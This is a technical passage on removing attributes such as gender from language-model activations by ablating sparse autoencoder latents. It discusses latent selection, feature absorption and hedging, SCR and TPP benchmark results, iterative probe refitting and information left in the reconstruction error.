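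A real SAE is trained with a sparsity penalty, so its training doesn't treat all rotations alike. But the penalty favours codes with few active latents, and these needn't isolate gender. Gupte and colleagues saw these two goals diverge when they trained Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations and fine-tuned an SAE on each generation. Fine-tuning largely restored reconstruction, and probes on the full code also recovered, but probes limited to the best few latents remained worse than in a matched model trained on real text. The results for Gemma-2-2B were less consistent and depended on the layer.

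### How selection misses latents

Researchers usually rank latents by attribution score and ablate the top n. A latent's attribution score is its contribution to the gap in a probe's output (d_i·w times the difference in mean activation). There is no good rule for choosing n. Karvonen and colleagues raised it until different SAEs got clearly different results, which makes sense for a benchmark but doesn't show that the ablation is complete. They found that larger models needed a larger n, and called choosing the best n an open problem.

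Rare latents rank low because the score averages over all texts. For example, forty latents might each represent a different women's college or club, and each might fire on 1% of women's biographies, with an activation of 5, and never on men's. If d_i·w is 0.4, each latent scores 5 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.02. A common latent that is only loosely connected to gender, with a mean difference of 0.5 and a d_i·w of 0.1, scores 0.05 and ranks above all forty. But if no biography activates more than one of the forty, together they identify 40% of the women with certainty, and a probe that uses only these latents would have an AUC of 0.70.

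The ranking misses other latents completely. A latent that never fires on the selection texts scores zero, whatever it does on other texts. A latent whose direction is at right angles to w also scores zero, even if it fires only for women. The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test takes the top signed scores, so it also leaves out latents with negative shares. Those latents push the old probe towards the wrong answer, but a fresh probe can learn to use them. SCR avoids this by ranking by absolute value.

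Even a careful selection can leave out relevant latents if it is capped at a fixed number. Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask to find latents that together reproduce a probe's score. Thirty latents received a weight above one half, but the team ablated only the top 16, to match the size of their other sets. That was reasonable for their comparison but would be a poor way to erase an attribute.

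Ranking by activations can also put the wrong latents first if the aim is to change the model's behaviour. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. They picked this example after the fact as an illustration, but sets of latents chosen with the model's gradients also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. Gradients don't solve the leakage problem, because a latent that doesn't affect the model's output has a gradient score of about zero, and a probe may still be able to predict gender from it.

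### More latents, more removal, more damage

Chanin ran SCR and TPP on four public SAEs, varying the number of ablated latents. SCR is the share of the possible improvement in a biased classifier that the ablation achieves. TPP is how much more accuracy the targeted probe loses than the other probes do. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Latents ablated | SCR, Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents | SCR, Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | SCR, GPT-2 Small, 32k latents | SCR, Llama-3.1-8B, 32k latents | TPP, Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents |
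|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.163 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.182 | 0.138 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.250 | 0.227 | 0.220 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.400 |

SCR never exceeds 0.41, so even the best of these ablations achieves less than half of the possible improvement. Returns also diminish quickly. In the smaller Gemma SAE, the first two latents each add 0.066 to SCR, and those between the 20th and the 50th each add about 0.0016.

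After 50 latents, SCR in that SAE falls from 0.410 to 0.302. This drop is probably real, because it is large compared with the variation between runs. The small declines in the larger Gemma SAE and in GPT-2 could be noise, and SCR in the Llama SAE was still rising slightly at 500 latents. A fall in SCR means the classifier is getting worse at its intended task, such as telling professions apart. By that stage, the extra latents are removing more useful signal than bias, or are shifting the scores away from the classifier's fixed cutoff.

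TPP keeps rising up to 500 latents, where it reaches 0.400, close to the 0.5 that the targeted probe would lose by falling from perfect accuracy to guessing. The contrast with SCR makes sense, because TPP is high when ablation damages one probe more than the others, while SCR is high only if a classifier still works. Neither metric uses a new probe trained after ablation, so the high TPP score doesn't mean the concept is gone.

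The results for the two Gemma SAEs are consistent with feature splitting. With 10 latents ablated, SCR is 0.287 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.174 for the one with 65,000. *SAEBench* found the same pattern in most of its SAE designs and suggested splitting as the cause. Another possible explanation is that ablating 10 latents changes a smaller fraction of a larger SAE. *SAEBench* rejects this because, in most designs, larger SAEs still did worse when it varied the number of ablated latents. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because if every concept splits into four latents, removing it takes four times as many ablations. In Chanin's figures, ablating 20 latents in the larger SAE gives 0.263, slightly better than the 0.215 from ablating 5 in the smaller one. With 100 latents ablated, the larger SAE no longer does worse.

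Some SAE designs, such as the Matryoshka SAE, resist splitting. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation from its first few thousand latents alone, then from a larger group, and finally from all of them, so the early latents have to cover broad concepts even when later ones are more specific. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had the best SCR at typical levels of sparsity, and their scores generally improved with width while those of most other designs fell. The advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M. Sparsity also affected scores, but not consistently. SCR was sometimes best with a moderate number of active latents, whereas TPP tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 active latents, far above the usual range.

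These rankings should be treated with some caution because Chanin, a co-author of *SAEBench*, now recommends against using SCR or TPP to compare SAEs. He tested both metrics on artificial activations built from known features. With 10 latents ablated, an SAE constructed to be perfect had a lower SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). One likely reason is that the unwanted attribute in these tests consisted of only one or two features. A perfect SAE represents it with at most two latents, so ablating 10 also removes at least eight others. The table is therefore better evidence of how removal changes with n in a given SAE than of which SAE is best.

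*ReSAE* (2026) also found damage from ablating many latents together. It tests a type of SAE intended for editing several layers at once. On sparse probing with five latents at the highest sparsity, the new SAEs scored 87.9% and ordinary ones 84.9%. But ordinary SAEs usually did better on SCR, especially with larger budgets, apparently because ablating the new latents together also removed useful signal. Concepts that are easier to read from a few latents therefore aren't necessarily easier to remove cleanly.

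Unlearning tests measure removal only among interventions that do limited damage to a model's other knowledge. *SAEBench* tests whether a model can be made to forget dangerous biology. It selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to large negative values whenever they fire. Among the settings that preserve at least 99% accuracy on questions about other subjects, it reports the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. In the public Gemma SAEs, this method worked best in earlier layers and caused almost no forgetting in the latest layer tested, at any SAE width.

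The limit on damage is a good idea, but the test checks only US history, geography, computer science and human aging, so an edit could ruin the model's knowledge of ordinary biology and still pass. Setting latents to negative values can also push the model towards wrong answers without removing what it knows. *SAEBench* itself notes that steering a few latents can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many.

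### Ablate, refit, repeat

One remedy is to ablate in rounds. The researcher ablates the top latents, trains a fresh probe on what remains, ranks the latents again by the new probe's weights, and repeats until fresh probes do no better than chance. Later rounds can find latents whose directions were orthogonal to the first probe, and redundant latents that the first probe didn't use.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, measured a similar loop that removes probe directions instead of SAE latents. Each round fits a probe and subtracts the activation's component along the probe's weights. The networks in the study tracked simple quantities, such as whether a bit string has contained an odd number of ones so far, or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. After the first round, newly fitted probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

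Progress was slow in the later rounds. On the bracket task, the layers had 128 dimensions, and Jiang stopped after removing 100 directions. Newly trained probes were still right 31% to 45% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. In larger pretrained models, removing up to 256 directions reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

Part of this slowness comes from the method. For an attribute with two values, removing the single direction that joins the two group averages makes them equal, which is enough to defeat every linear probe on the data used for the edit. A probe's weights usually point in a different direction, because they also depend on how the activations vary within each group. Removing the direction of the weights therefore leaves some of the difference in averages for the next probe to detect. So needing 100 rounds doesn't mean that the network stored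 the attribute in 100 separate places.

After enough rounds, the loop also damages the model more generally. For a transformer on the bracket task, removing 32 probe directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, while removing 32 random ones reduced it by only 4%. With 100 directions, the reductions were 93% and 59%, so much of the damage would have happened whichever directions Jiang had removed. An SAE loop needs the same comparison in every round, with suitably matched random latents.

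If the loop keeps the reconstruction error, no number of rounds will remove the gender information in it. Rare latents also slow progress. In the example with forty latents for colleges and clubs, ablating ten per round lowers the AUC by only 0.05 per round. Ablating a broad latent that carries both gender and profession may lower the AUC faster but harm the profession classifier much more. The loop should therefore track accuracy on the intended task and stop when the loss in accuracy outweighs the reduction in leakage. It should also rank latents on balanced texts, or it will select nursing latents merely because most nurses in the data are women.

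Overfitting becomes a bigger problem as the remaining signal gets weaker. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a probe trained on a few thousand texts can find accidental differences between the groups. The latents that match those differences rank highly, and ablating them does damage without removing any gender information that would show up in new texts. Using new training texts in each round and requiring a latent to rank highly on two separate samples would reduce this problem.

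Repeated testing can also make the loop stop too early. Suppose the true AUC has settled at 0.55 and the researcher stops as soon as a test gives 0.52 or less. With 1,000 test texts, half of them about women, a single test gives such a low result by chance about 5% of the time. Over ten rounds with a new test sample each time, the probability is about 40%. The researcher would then report 0.52 when the attribute is still readable at 0.55. A final test on texts not used in the loop avoids this bias.

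A loop that relies on linear probes can finish while a nonlinear probe can still detect the attribute, as one could in the toy network of Samanta and colleagues. Adding a nonlinear probe to the loop may not be enough. Jiang cites an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) in which erasure that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe did not protect against another. The final test should therefore include a type of probe that the loop never used.

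The loop also loses one of SHIFT's main advantages, which is that it doesn't need data that separate gender from profession. Training new gender probes requires such data in every round. Someone who has the data and only wants to block linear probes can use LEACE, which does this in one step. The SAE loop is more useful as a diagnostic, because each round produces a list of latents to inspect. If latents for pronouns appear in the first round and latents for women's colleges in the third, the researcher learns which cues the original selection missed.

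## Specific latents that absorb a general attribute

In feature absorption, a latent that seems unrelated to an attribute keeps that attribute readable after an ablation. For example, a latent for the word "short" can also carry the direction for "starts with S", while the "starts with S" latent stays off whenever "short" appears. Absorption is harder to notice than an ordinary split because the general latent still looks complete, so a researcher who ablates it has little reason to look for others.

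### Why training favours absorption

Absorption needs a hierarchy, in which a specific feature appears only when a general one does. For example, "short" is one of many words that start with S. An SAE could have one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short", and activate both on the word "short". It gets the same reconstruction from a sparser code by adding the S direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and keeping the general latent off on that word.

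Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple case that absorption lowers the training loss. Let f₁ and f₂ be orthogonal unit vectors for the general and specific features, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, set the amount of absorption. The general latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The specific latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

If only the general feature is present, the general latent activates at 1, the specific one stays at 0, and the SAE rebuilds f₁ exactly. If both are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

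(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is also exact, whatever the value of δ. But the two activations now add up to 2 − δ. If both features appear together with probability p₁₁ and the general one appears alone with probability p₁₀, the average total activation is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The loss always decreases as δ increases, so it is smallest at δ = 1, where the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature is present.

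The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction get longer as it absorbs the general attribute. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, so the latent has to activate more strongly to compensate. With full absorption, the total activation for an input with both features is then √2, as it is for the single blue-square latent, instead of 2. The saving is smaller than in the proof, but there is still an incentive for absorption.

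The reconstruction term can't prevent this, because the reconstruction is perfect throughout. It is also the only part of the loss directly tied to the model's behaviour, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Replacing the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents doesn't help either. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy SAE with such a limit, where absorbing one latent allows another to be active.

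### What ablation leaves in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data made from four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then allowed feature 1 to appear only alongside feature 0, still in 5% of inputs, and the SAE showed feature absorption.

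The table shows how ablating latent 0, the apparent latent for feature 0, affects that feature. It omits features 2 and 3, which the SAE still represented correctly, and scales the activations as in the proof.

| Input | Share of inputs | Latent 0 | Latent 1 | Left after ablating latent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Feature 0 only | 20% | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
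| Features 0 and 1 | 5% | 0 | 1 | Both features, at full strength |

The ablation completely removes feature 0's direction from four in five of the inputs that had it and leaves it intact in the rest, for an average reduction of 80%. A fresh probe for feature 0 would have an AUC of only 0.60, but it would detect feature 0 with certainty in every input that contains feature 1.

Ablating latent 1 as well would finish the job, but it would also delete feature 1.

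Absorption is often partial. When the researchers let the strength of feature 0 vary, the general latent fired weakly alongside the specific one. The specific latent can't represent a change in one feature's strength relative to the other's, so the general latent makes up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent activated at 1.27 and the general one at 0.22. Ablating the general latent would therefore remove only about a fifth of feature 0 from such an input, and checking whether that latent is active would not reveal the problem because it still fires.

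Absorption can also happen when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, feature 0 was absent in 5% of the cases where feature 1 appeared. The general latent activated at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 was alone, so ablating that latent would leave about a third of feature 0 behind in the shared cases. This matters for attributes like gender, which are correlated with many other things but rarely implied by them.

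### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

The best-documented case in a real language model comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They scored its answer as the logit (raw output score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.

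Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe can identify its first letter as S. Latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

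Ablating latent 1085 on the word "short" lowered the answer score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Latent 1085 might have affected spelling through something else to do with "short", so the researchers removed the S probe's direction from it and repeated the ablation. The effect almost disappeared, so the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the small part of latent 1085 that points along the S probe.

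A cosine of 0.12 means that only about 1.4% of the squared length of latent 1085's direction lies along the probe. Ablating the latent to remove first-letter information also removes the other 98.6%, which presumably includes most of what the SAE represents about the word. Subtracting only the part along the probe would remove less, but it requires a labelled probe and is a different method, removal by projection.

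### Leaks in particular words

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model gave by zeroing the latent for the correct letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual activation. In the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the edit succeeded completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the experiment did not test whether it was the cause in each case.

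Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example involving gender in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent. The researchers did not ablate these latents or probe for gender afterwards. If the name latents carry the female direction, as the "short" latent carries the S direction, then ablating the general latent would leave gender readable for characters called Lily and Sue.

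Latents for professions could cause a similar problem. For example, if nurses in the training text are mostly women, a nursing latent might absorb part of the female direction, as in the toy model with imperfect overlap, and leak gender for nurses in particular.

Average scores can easily hide such a leak. If ablation removed all gender information from 95% of women's biographies but left it untouched in the 5% where an absorbing latent fires, a fresh probe would identify those 5% with certainty and guess for everyone else. Its AUC would be about 0.525, which is hard to tell from chance on a test set of 1,000 biographies.

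Two other measurements would detect the leakage. One is the share of women the probe identifies at a strict cutoff. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of men, this probe would still identify about 6% of women, compared with 1% by guessing. The other is a breakdown of the results by word, name or profession, which also indicates where to look for the absorbing latents.

### The absorption rate

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for first letters. They first used k-sparse probes to find the main latents for each letter, including any obvious splits. They then collected the words that a linear probe on the full activation classified correctly but on which none of the main latents activated. For each of these words, or a random 200 per letter if there were more, they used a gradient-based approximation to estimate the effect of ablating each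 active latent.

A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect on the answer score must exceed that of the next latent by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

number of absorbed words / number of words with that letter that the probe gets right

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. Most absorbing latents had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15, so any cutoff between 0 and 0.05 should give similar results. The researchers say any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should also give similar results.

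They think the rate is probably too low because it misses two kinds of cases. When several latents share the absorbed direction, none has a clearly larger effect than the others, so the absorption isn't counted. Partial absorption is also missed, because a word isn't counted if its main latent fires even weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

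The same steps could help with erasure. A researcher could take the texts that a gender probe classifies correctly even though the chosen gender latents don't activate, and list the latents that contribute most to the probe's score on those texts. This search would rank the "short" latent at or near the top, whereas averaging over all texts would rank it near the bottom because the word is rare.

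### Does the standard score overcount?

*SAEBench* replaced the ablation step with arithmetic on the probe's direction, so that the test would work at every layer and detect partial and shared absorption. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, it adds up what the main latents contribute along the probe. If this is less than the activation's own component along the probe, it also adds up the contributions of other latents that point the same way. The score for the word is

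A / (A + M)

where M is the contribution of the main latents and A is that of the others. A word whose main latents account for the whole component scores 0. The overall score is the average over all the words the probe gets right.

By default, the benchmark counts any latent with a positive contribution towards A, however small, and doesn't limit how many latents count. Its settings can be changed to make these criteria stricter.

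In an invented example, an activation has a component of 10 along the probe. The main latent contributes 8, forty unrelated latents contribute +0.1 each, and another forty contribute −0.05 each. The score counts only the positive contributions, so it is 4/(4 + 8), or 0.33, even though no latent has absorbed anything in the sense of the "short" case. The score would also be too high as a measure of leakage, because ablating the main latent would leave a component of 2, or 20%.

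Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* compared the projection and ablation tests on a different property, whether a word is capitalised. His projection test was stricter than SAEBench's defaults because it required one latent to dominate the others. It flagged 12% of 130 candidate words in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation test flagged none of 727 candidates in Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

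The zero doesn't seem to come from a failure of the ablation test. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and at the same layer the test found absorption of first letters at a rate of 0.045. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, lowering accuracy to about 90%, the rate for first letters was still 0.017 to 0.035.

This blog post covers only one property and one family of SAEs, though its code is public. The 12% is only modestly above the random baseline, and their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The result is reasonable evidence that a projection score can be positive where the model doesn't rely on any single substitute latent, but weak evidence about how much the standard score overcounts in general. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks leaves out the absorption score, so it doesn't help here.

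The dispute matters less for erasure than for judging SAEs, since the two tests measure different things. The ablation test comes closer to measuring whether the model will keep using an attribute, but it also depends on how well the model does the task. In Dvořák's spelling runs, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed at about 0.60. If someone might train a probe on the edited activations, information spread thinly over forty latents is still a leak, whether or not it counts as absorption. A more direct measure would be the component along the probe that remains after ablating the main latents, including negative contributions and the reconstruction error. Checking other directions would still require a fresh probe.

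Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the SAEBench test as requiring a minimum cosine of 0.025 and other latents that supply at least 40% of the component along the probe. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average score and a stricter "full absorption", in which the main latents are essentially off and one other latent supplies at least 40%. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

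Some papers even use the word for something close to the opposite. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study cases in which latents for apples, bananas and pears merge into a single latent for fruit. In their model, each specific concept is the general direction plus a distinctive part of length α, and every active latent costs λ. If k specific concepts are present at once, separate latents cost λk and reconstruct the input exactly. One general latent costs λ plus an error of α²k. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

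λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

When an input contains only one specific concept, no sparsity penalty is large enough to favor the general latent over the specific one, because either choice uses one latent and the specific one reconstructs the input better. The specific latent's direction includes the general direction, so the result is what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. A single word like "short" or "Lily" is probably closer to this case than to the merging that Zhang and colleagues describe.

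### Width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained themselves for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. This makes sense because a wider SAE has more room for latents like "short", and turning the general latent off helps a sparser one more. Rates differed greatly between letters but did not vary in any obvious pattern across layers.

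In Dvořák's figures for 16,000-latent SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.010 with an average of 445 active latents per token and 0.127 with an average of 22. The curve for last letters had the same shape.

Using a less sparse SAE therefore reduces absorption but makes the latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues found that the main letter latents in very sparse SAEs rarely fired on words with other first letters but missed many words with the right one. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. When such a latent is ablated, the attribute still leaks through on the words it misses, and the wrong words it fires on are altered unnecessarily. No single latent did as well as the linear probe on both measures together.

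### Designs that resist absorption

Matryoshka SAEs address the cause of absorption by requiring the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation without the others. If a general latent in this first group did not activate on "Lily", the group's own reconstruction error would increase, because the "Lily" latent in a later group could not compensate.

Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with a standard one (BatchTopK) on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents in each and an average of 40 active. The absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the standard one. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, and the standard one needed three. These scores come from SAEBench's evaluation, so the 0.49 isn't comparable with the much lower rates from ablation tests. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate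 latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both.

The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The lost variance goes into the reconstruction error, which ablating latents can't change.

A less obvious problem is feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging* as almost the reverse of absorption. It occurs when an SAE has too few latents to give each of two correlated features its own. The latent for one feature then includes some of the other, because this lowers the squared error. In a toy SAE with one latent and two hierarchical features, the latent's cosine similarity with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because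 mixing in the specific feature didn't make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can itself cause a leak. Suppose the latent in that toy SAE reads and writes along the same direction, with no offset, and a researcher subtracts its contribution from an input that has only the general feature. The subtraction removes 94% of the general feature but also moves the input to about −0.24 along the specific feature's direction. An input that never had the general feature stays at 0 along that direction, so a newly trained probe could tell the two apart.

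Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Researchers measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, training further, and checking how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. Relative to a random-direction baseline, hedging fell sharply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never to zero. The first group in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so it is particularly prone to hedging.

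Their partial remedy relies on hedging adding some of the specific feature to what the general latent responds to, while absorption subtracts some. Giving the inner groups less weight in the training loss lets the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model with one inner group, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) compared with both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption remained low. But spurious correlation removal (SCR) was better when the inner groups had more weight, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They expect some absorption and hedging to remain, because one set of weights can't suit every pair of features.

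*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself by assigning each specific latent a parent and letting it fire only when the parent does. This makes complete absorption between the two impossible, because the specific latent cannot fire while the general one is off. The parent could still fire weakly while the specific latent carried most of the general direction. To discourage this, the training loss also scores the reconstruction from each level together with the levels above it, starting with the most general latents alone. Cao and colleagues report that the design matches or beats the best existing SAEs on absorption at many sizes and performs comparably to Matryoshka SAEs overall.

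They also show why it isn't enough to check that a general latent fires whenever a specific one does. One of their latents fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning", but it also fires weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" does. Ablating the time latent would do little to political content. They therefore also require the general latent's decoder direction to align with a probe for the specific concept, which excludes this pair. This is still not quite sufficient for erasure, because the specific latent may still carry some of the general direction. The top level of the tree is probably also prone to hedging, since it has to reconstruct activations with relatively few latents.

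## Information in the reconstruction error

Better dictionaries reduce splitting and absorption, but ablation can only remove information that some latent represents. If the edit keeps the reconstruction error e, ablating every latent would still leave e plus a constant, including any gender information that a newly trained probe can read from e alone.

Gender information can end up in the error when the SAE has no latent for a rare cue, such as the name of a small women's college, or when a latent responds too weakly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations they replace. If a gender latent should add 3.0 to a probe's score but adds only 2.7, ablating it leaves the other 0.3 in the error.

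Activation thresholds can also leave weak cues in the reconstruction error. Gemma Scope SAEs keep a latent at zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold for a gender latent is 1, a cue of strength 3 activates the latent and ablation removes the cue, but a cue of strength 0.8 leaves the latent off and goes entirely into the error. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents can have the same problem on tokens where many other latents respond more strongly.

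### Keeping the error or dropping it

Dropping the error removes any gender information in it, but also everything else the SAE missed, some of which the model needs. In the Pythia-70M SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error made up only 1–15% of the variance, yet the model broke down without the residual-stream errors. Removing the errors for attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm.

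According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a language model's activations with SAE reconstructions raised its loss more than random changes of the same size did. In follow-up work by others, this gap disappeared when the comparison change was made along the difference between two real activations. Changes in random directions seem to harm models unusually little, so SAE errors may not be unusually harmful for their size.

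When the reconstruction error is dropped, probe accuracy may fall because of the SAE's reconstruction rather than the ablation of the chosen latents. A reconstruction-only control, which drops the error but ablates nothing, helps separate the two effects. Dropping the error can also raise accuracy. If the SAE exaggerates the difference between women and men, the error partly cancels the exaggeration, so dropping it widens the difference and can make gender easier for the probe to detect.

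Whether to keep the reconstruction error depends on how the activation will be used. If a profession classifier takes the activation as input directly, damage to the later layers doesn't matter, and dropping the error is reasonable as long as the classifier still works. If a language model must continue generating text from the activation, the researcher will usually need to keep the error and measure how much information about the attribute it contains.

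However, keeping the error doesn't always preserve the behaviour. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia's ability to match verbs to singular and plural subjects by ablating just a few latents while leaving all the errors in place. The errors evidently held no copy of the subject's number that the model could use, although a probe might still have found one.

### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They excluded roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit the matrix M that best predicts the error e from the activation h (e ≈ Mh), and tested it on the rest.

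M predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. High values suggest that the SAE mostly fails to learn some regions of the activation space. For example, if it had no latents for some set of directions, the error would contain the activation's whole component along them, which is a linear function of h.

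By contrast, the nonlinear part of the error, which M can't predict, stayed roughly constant in middle layers as the SAEs got wider, provided the average number of active latents didn't change. In some other layers it shrank a little.

One explanation divides the error into features the SAE hasn't learned, dense content that a sparse code can't represent well, and mistakes in representing the features it has learned. A wider SAE learns more of the missing features, so the linear part shrinks, but the mistakes remain. To check this, the researchers treated an SAE's outputs as artificial activations, hid some of the latents, and added noise to imitate the dense content and the mistakes. Their estimates of the dense content and the mistakes correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of random vectors, though, so it depends on real activations having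 a structure similar to the SAE's outputs.

New SAEs trained on each part of the error gave weaker support, leaving 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. A slower, more careful method of choosing latent activations reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. If that part does consist of mistakes, most of them are probably in the latents' directions rather than their activations. Restoring either part reduced the language model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size.

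These results are good evidence that SAEs from 2024 missed many linear features, but they don't show whether gender was among them. If the nonlinear part has the same average for women and men, the gap in the error is

Δe = MΔh

This depends on what M does to a single vector, Δh, whereas the figures of 15% to 72% measure how much of the error M predicts across thousands of dimensions. Even if M predicts 72% of the error, the SAE could have captured gender perfectly, in which case M would map Δh to zero. The SAE could also have missed gender completely when M predicts only 15%.

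A linear probe may still be able to read gender from the nonlinear part of the error. "Nonlinear" here means that this part isn't a linear function of h. In the threshold example, the error contains 0.8 for a weak cue and nothing for a strong one, which no linear function of the cue's strength can match. But the error is still higher on average for women than for men, and a linear probe can use that difference.

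### Why explained variance is a poor guide

SAEs can report nearly perfect reconstruction and still miss a lot. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the unusually large values that language models produce in a few dimensions at certain tokens. Because of these values, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost exactly. If it holds a share p of the variance, then approximately

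fraction missed in the other directions = fraction missed overall / (1 − p)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, dividing the reported error by 1 − p, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, multiplies it by about 890. SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction, where most information about the text presumably lies. Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs themselves with only four latents per dimension, so larger public ones may do better. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer set of public SAEs, the fraction of variance missed outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the fraction missed overall.

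The size of the reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict the damage from dropping it. The SAEs in *ReSAE* explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the language model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

### A truth probe and a code probe

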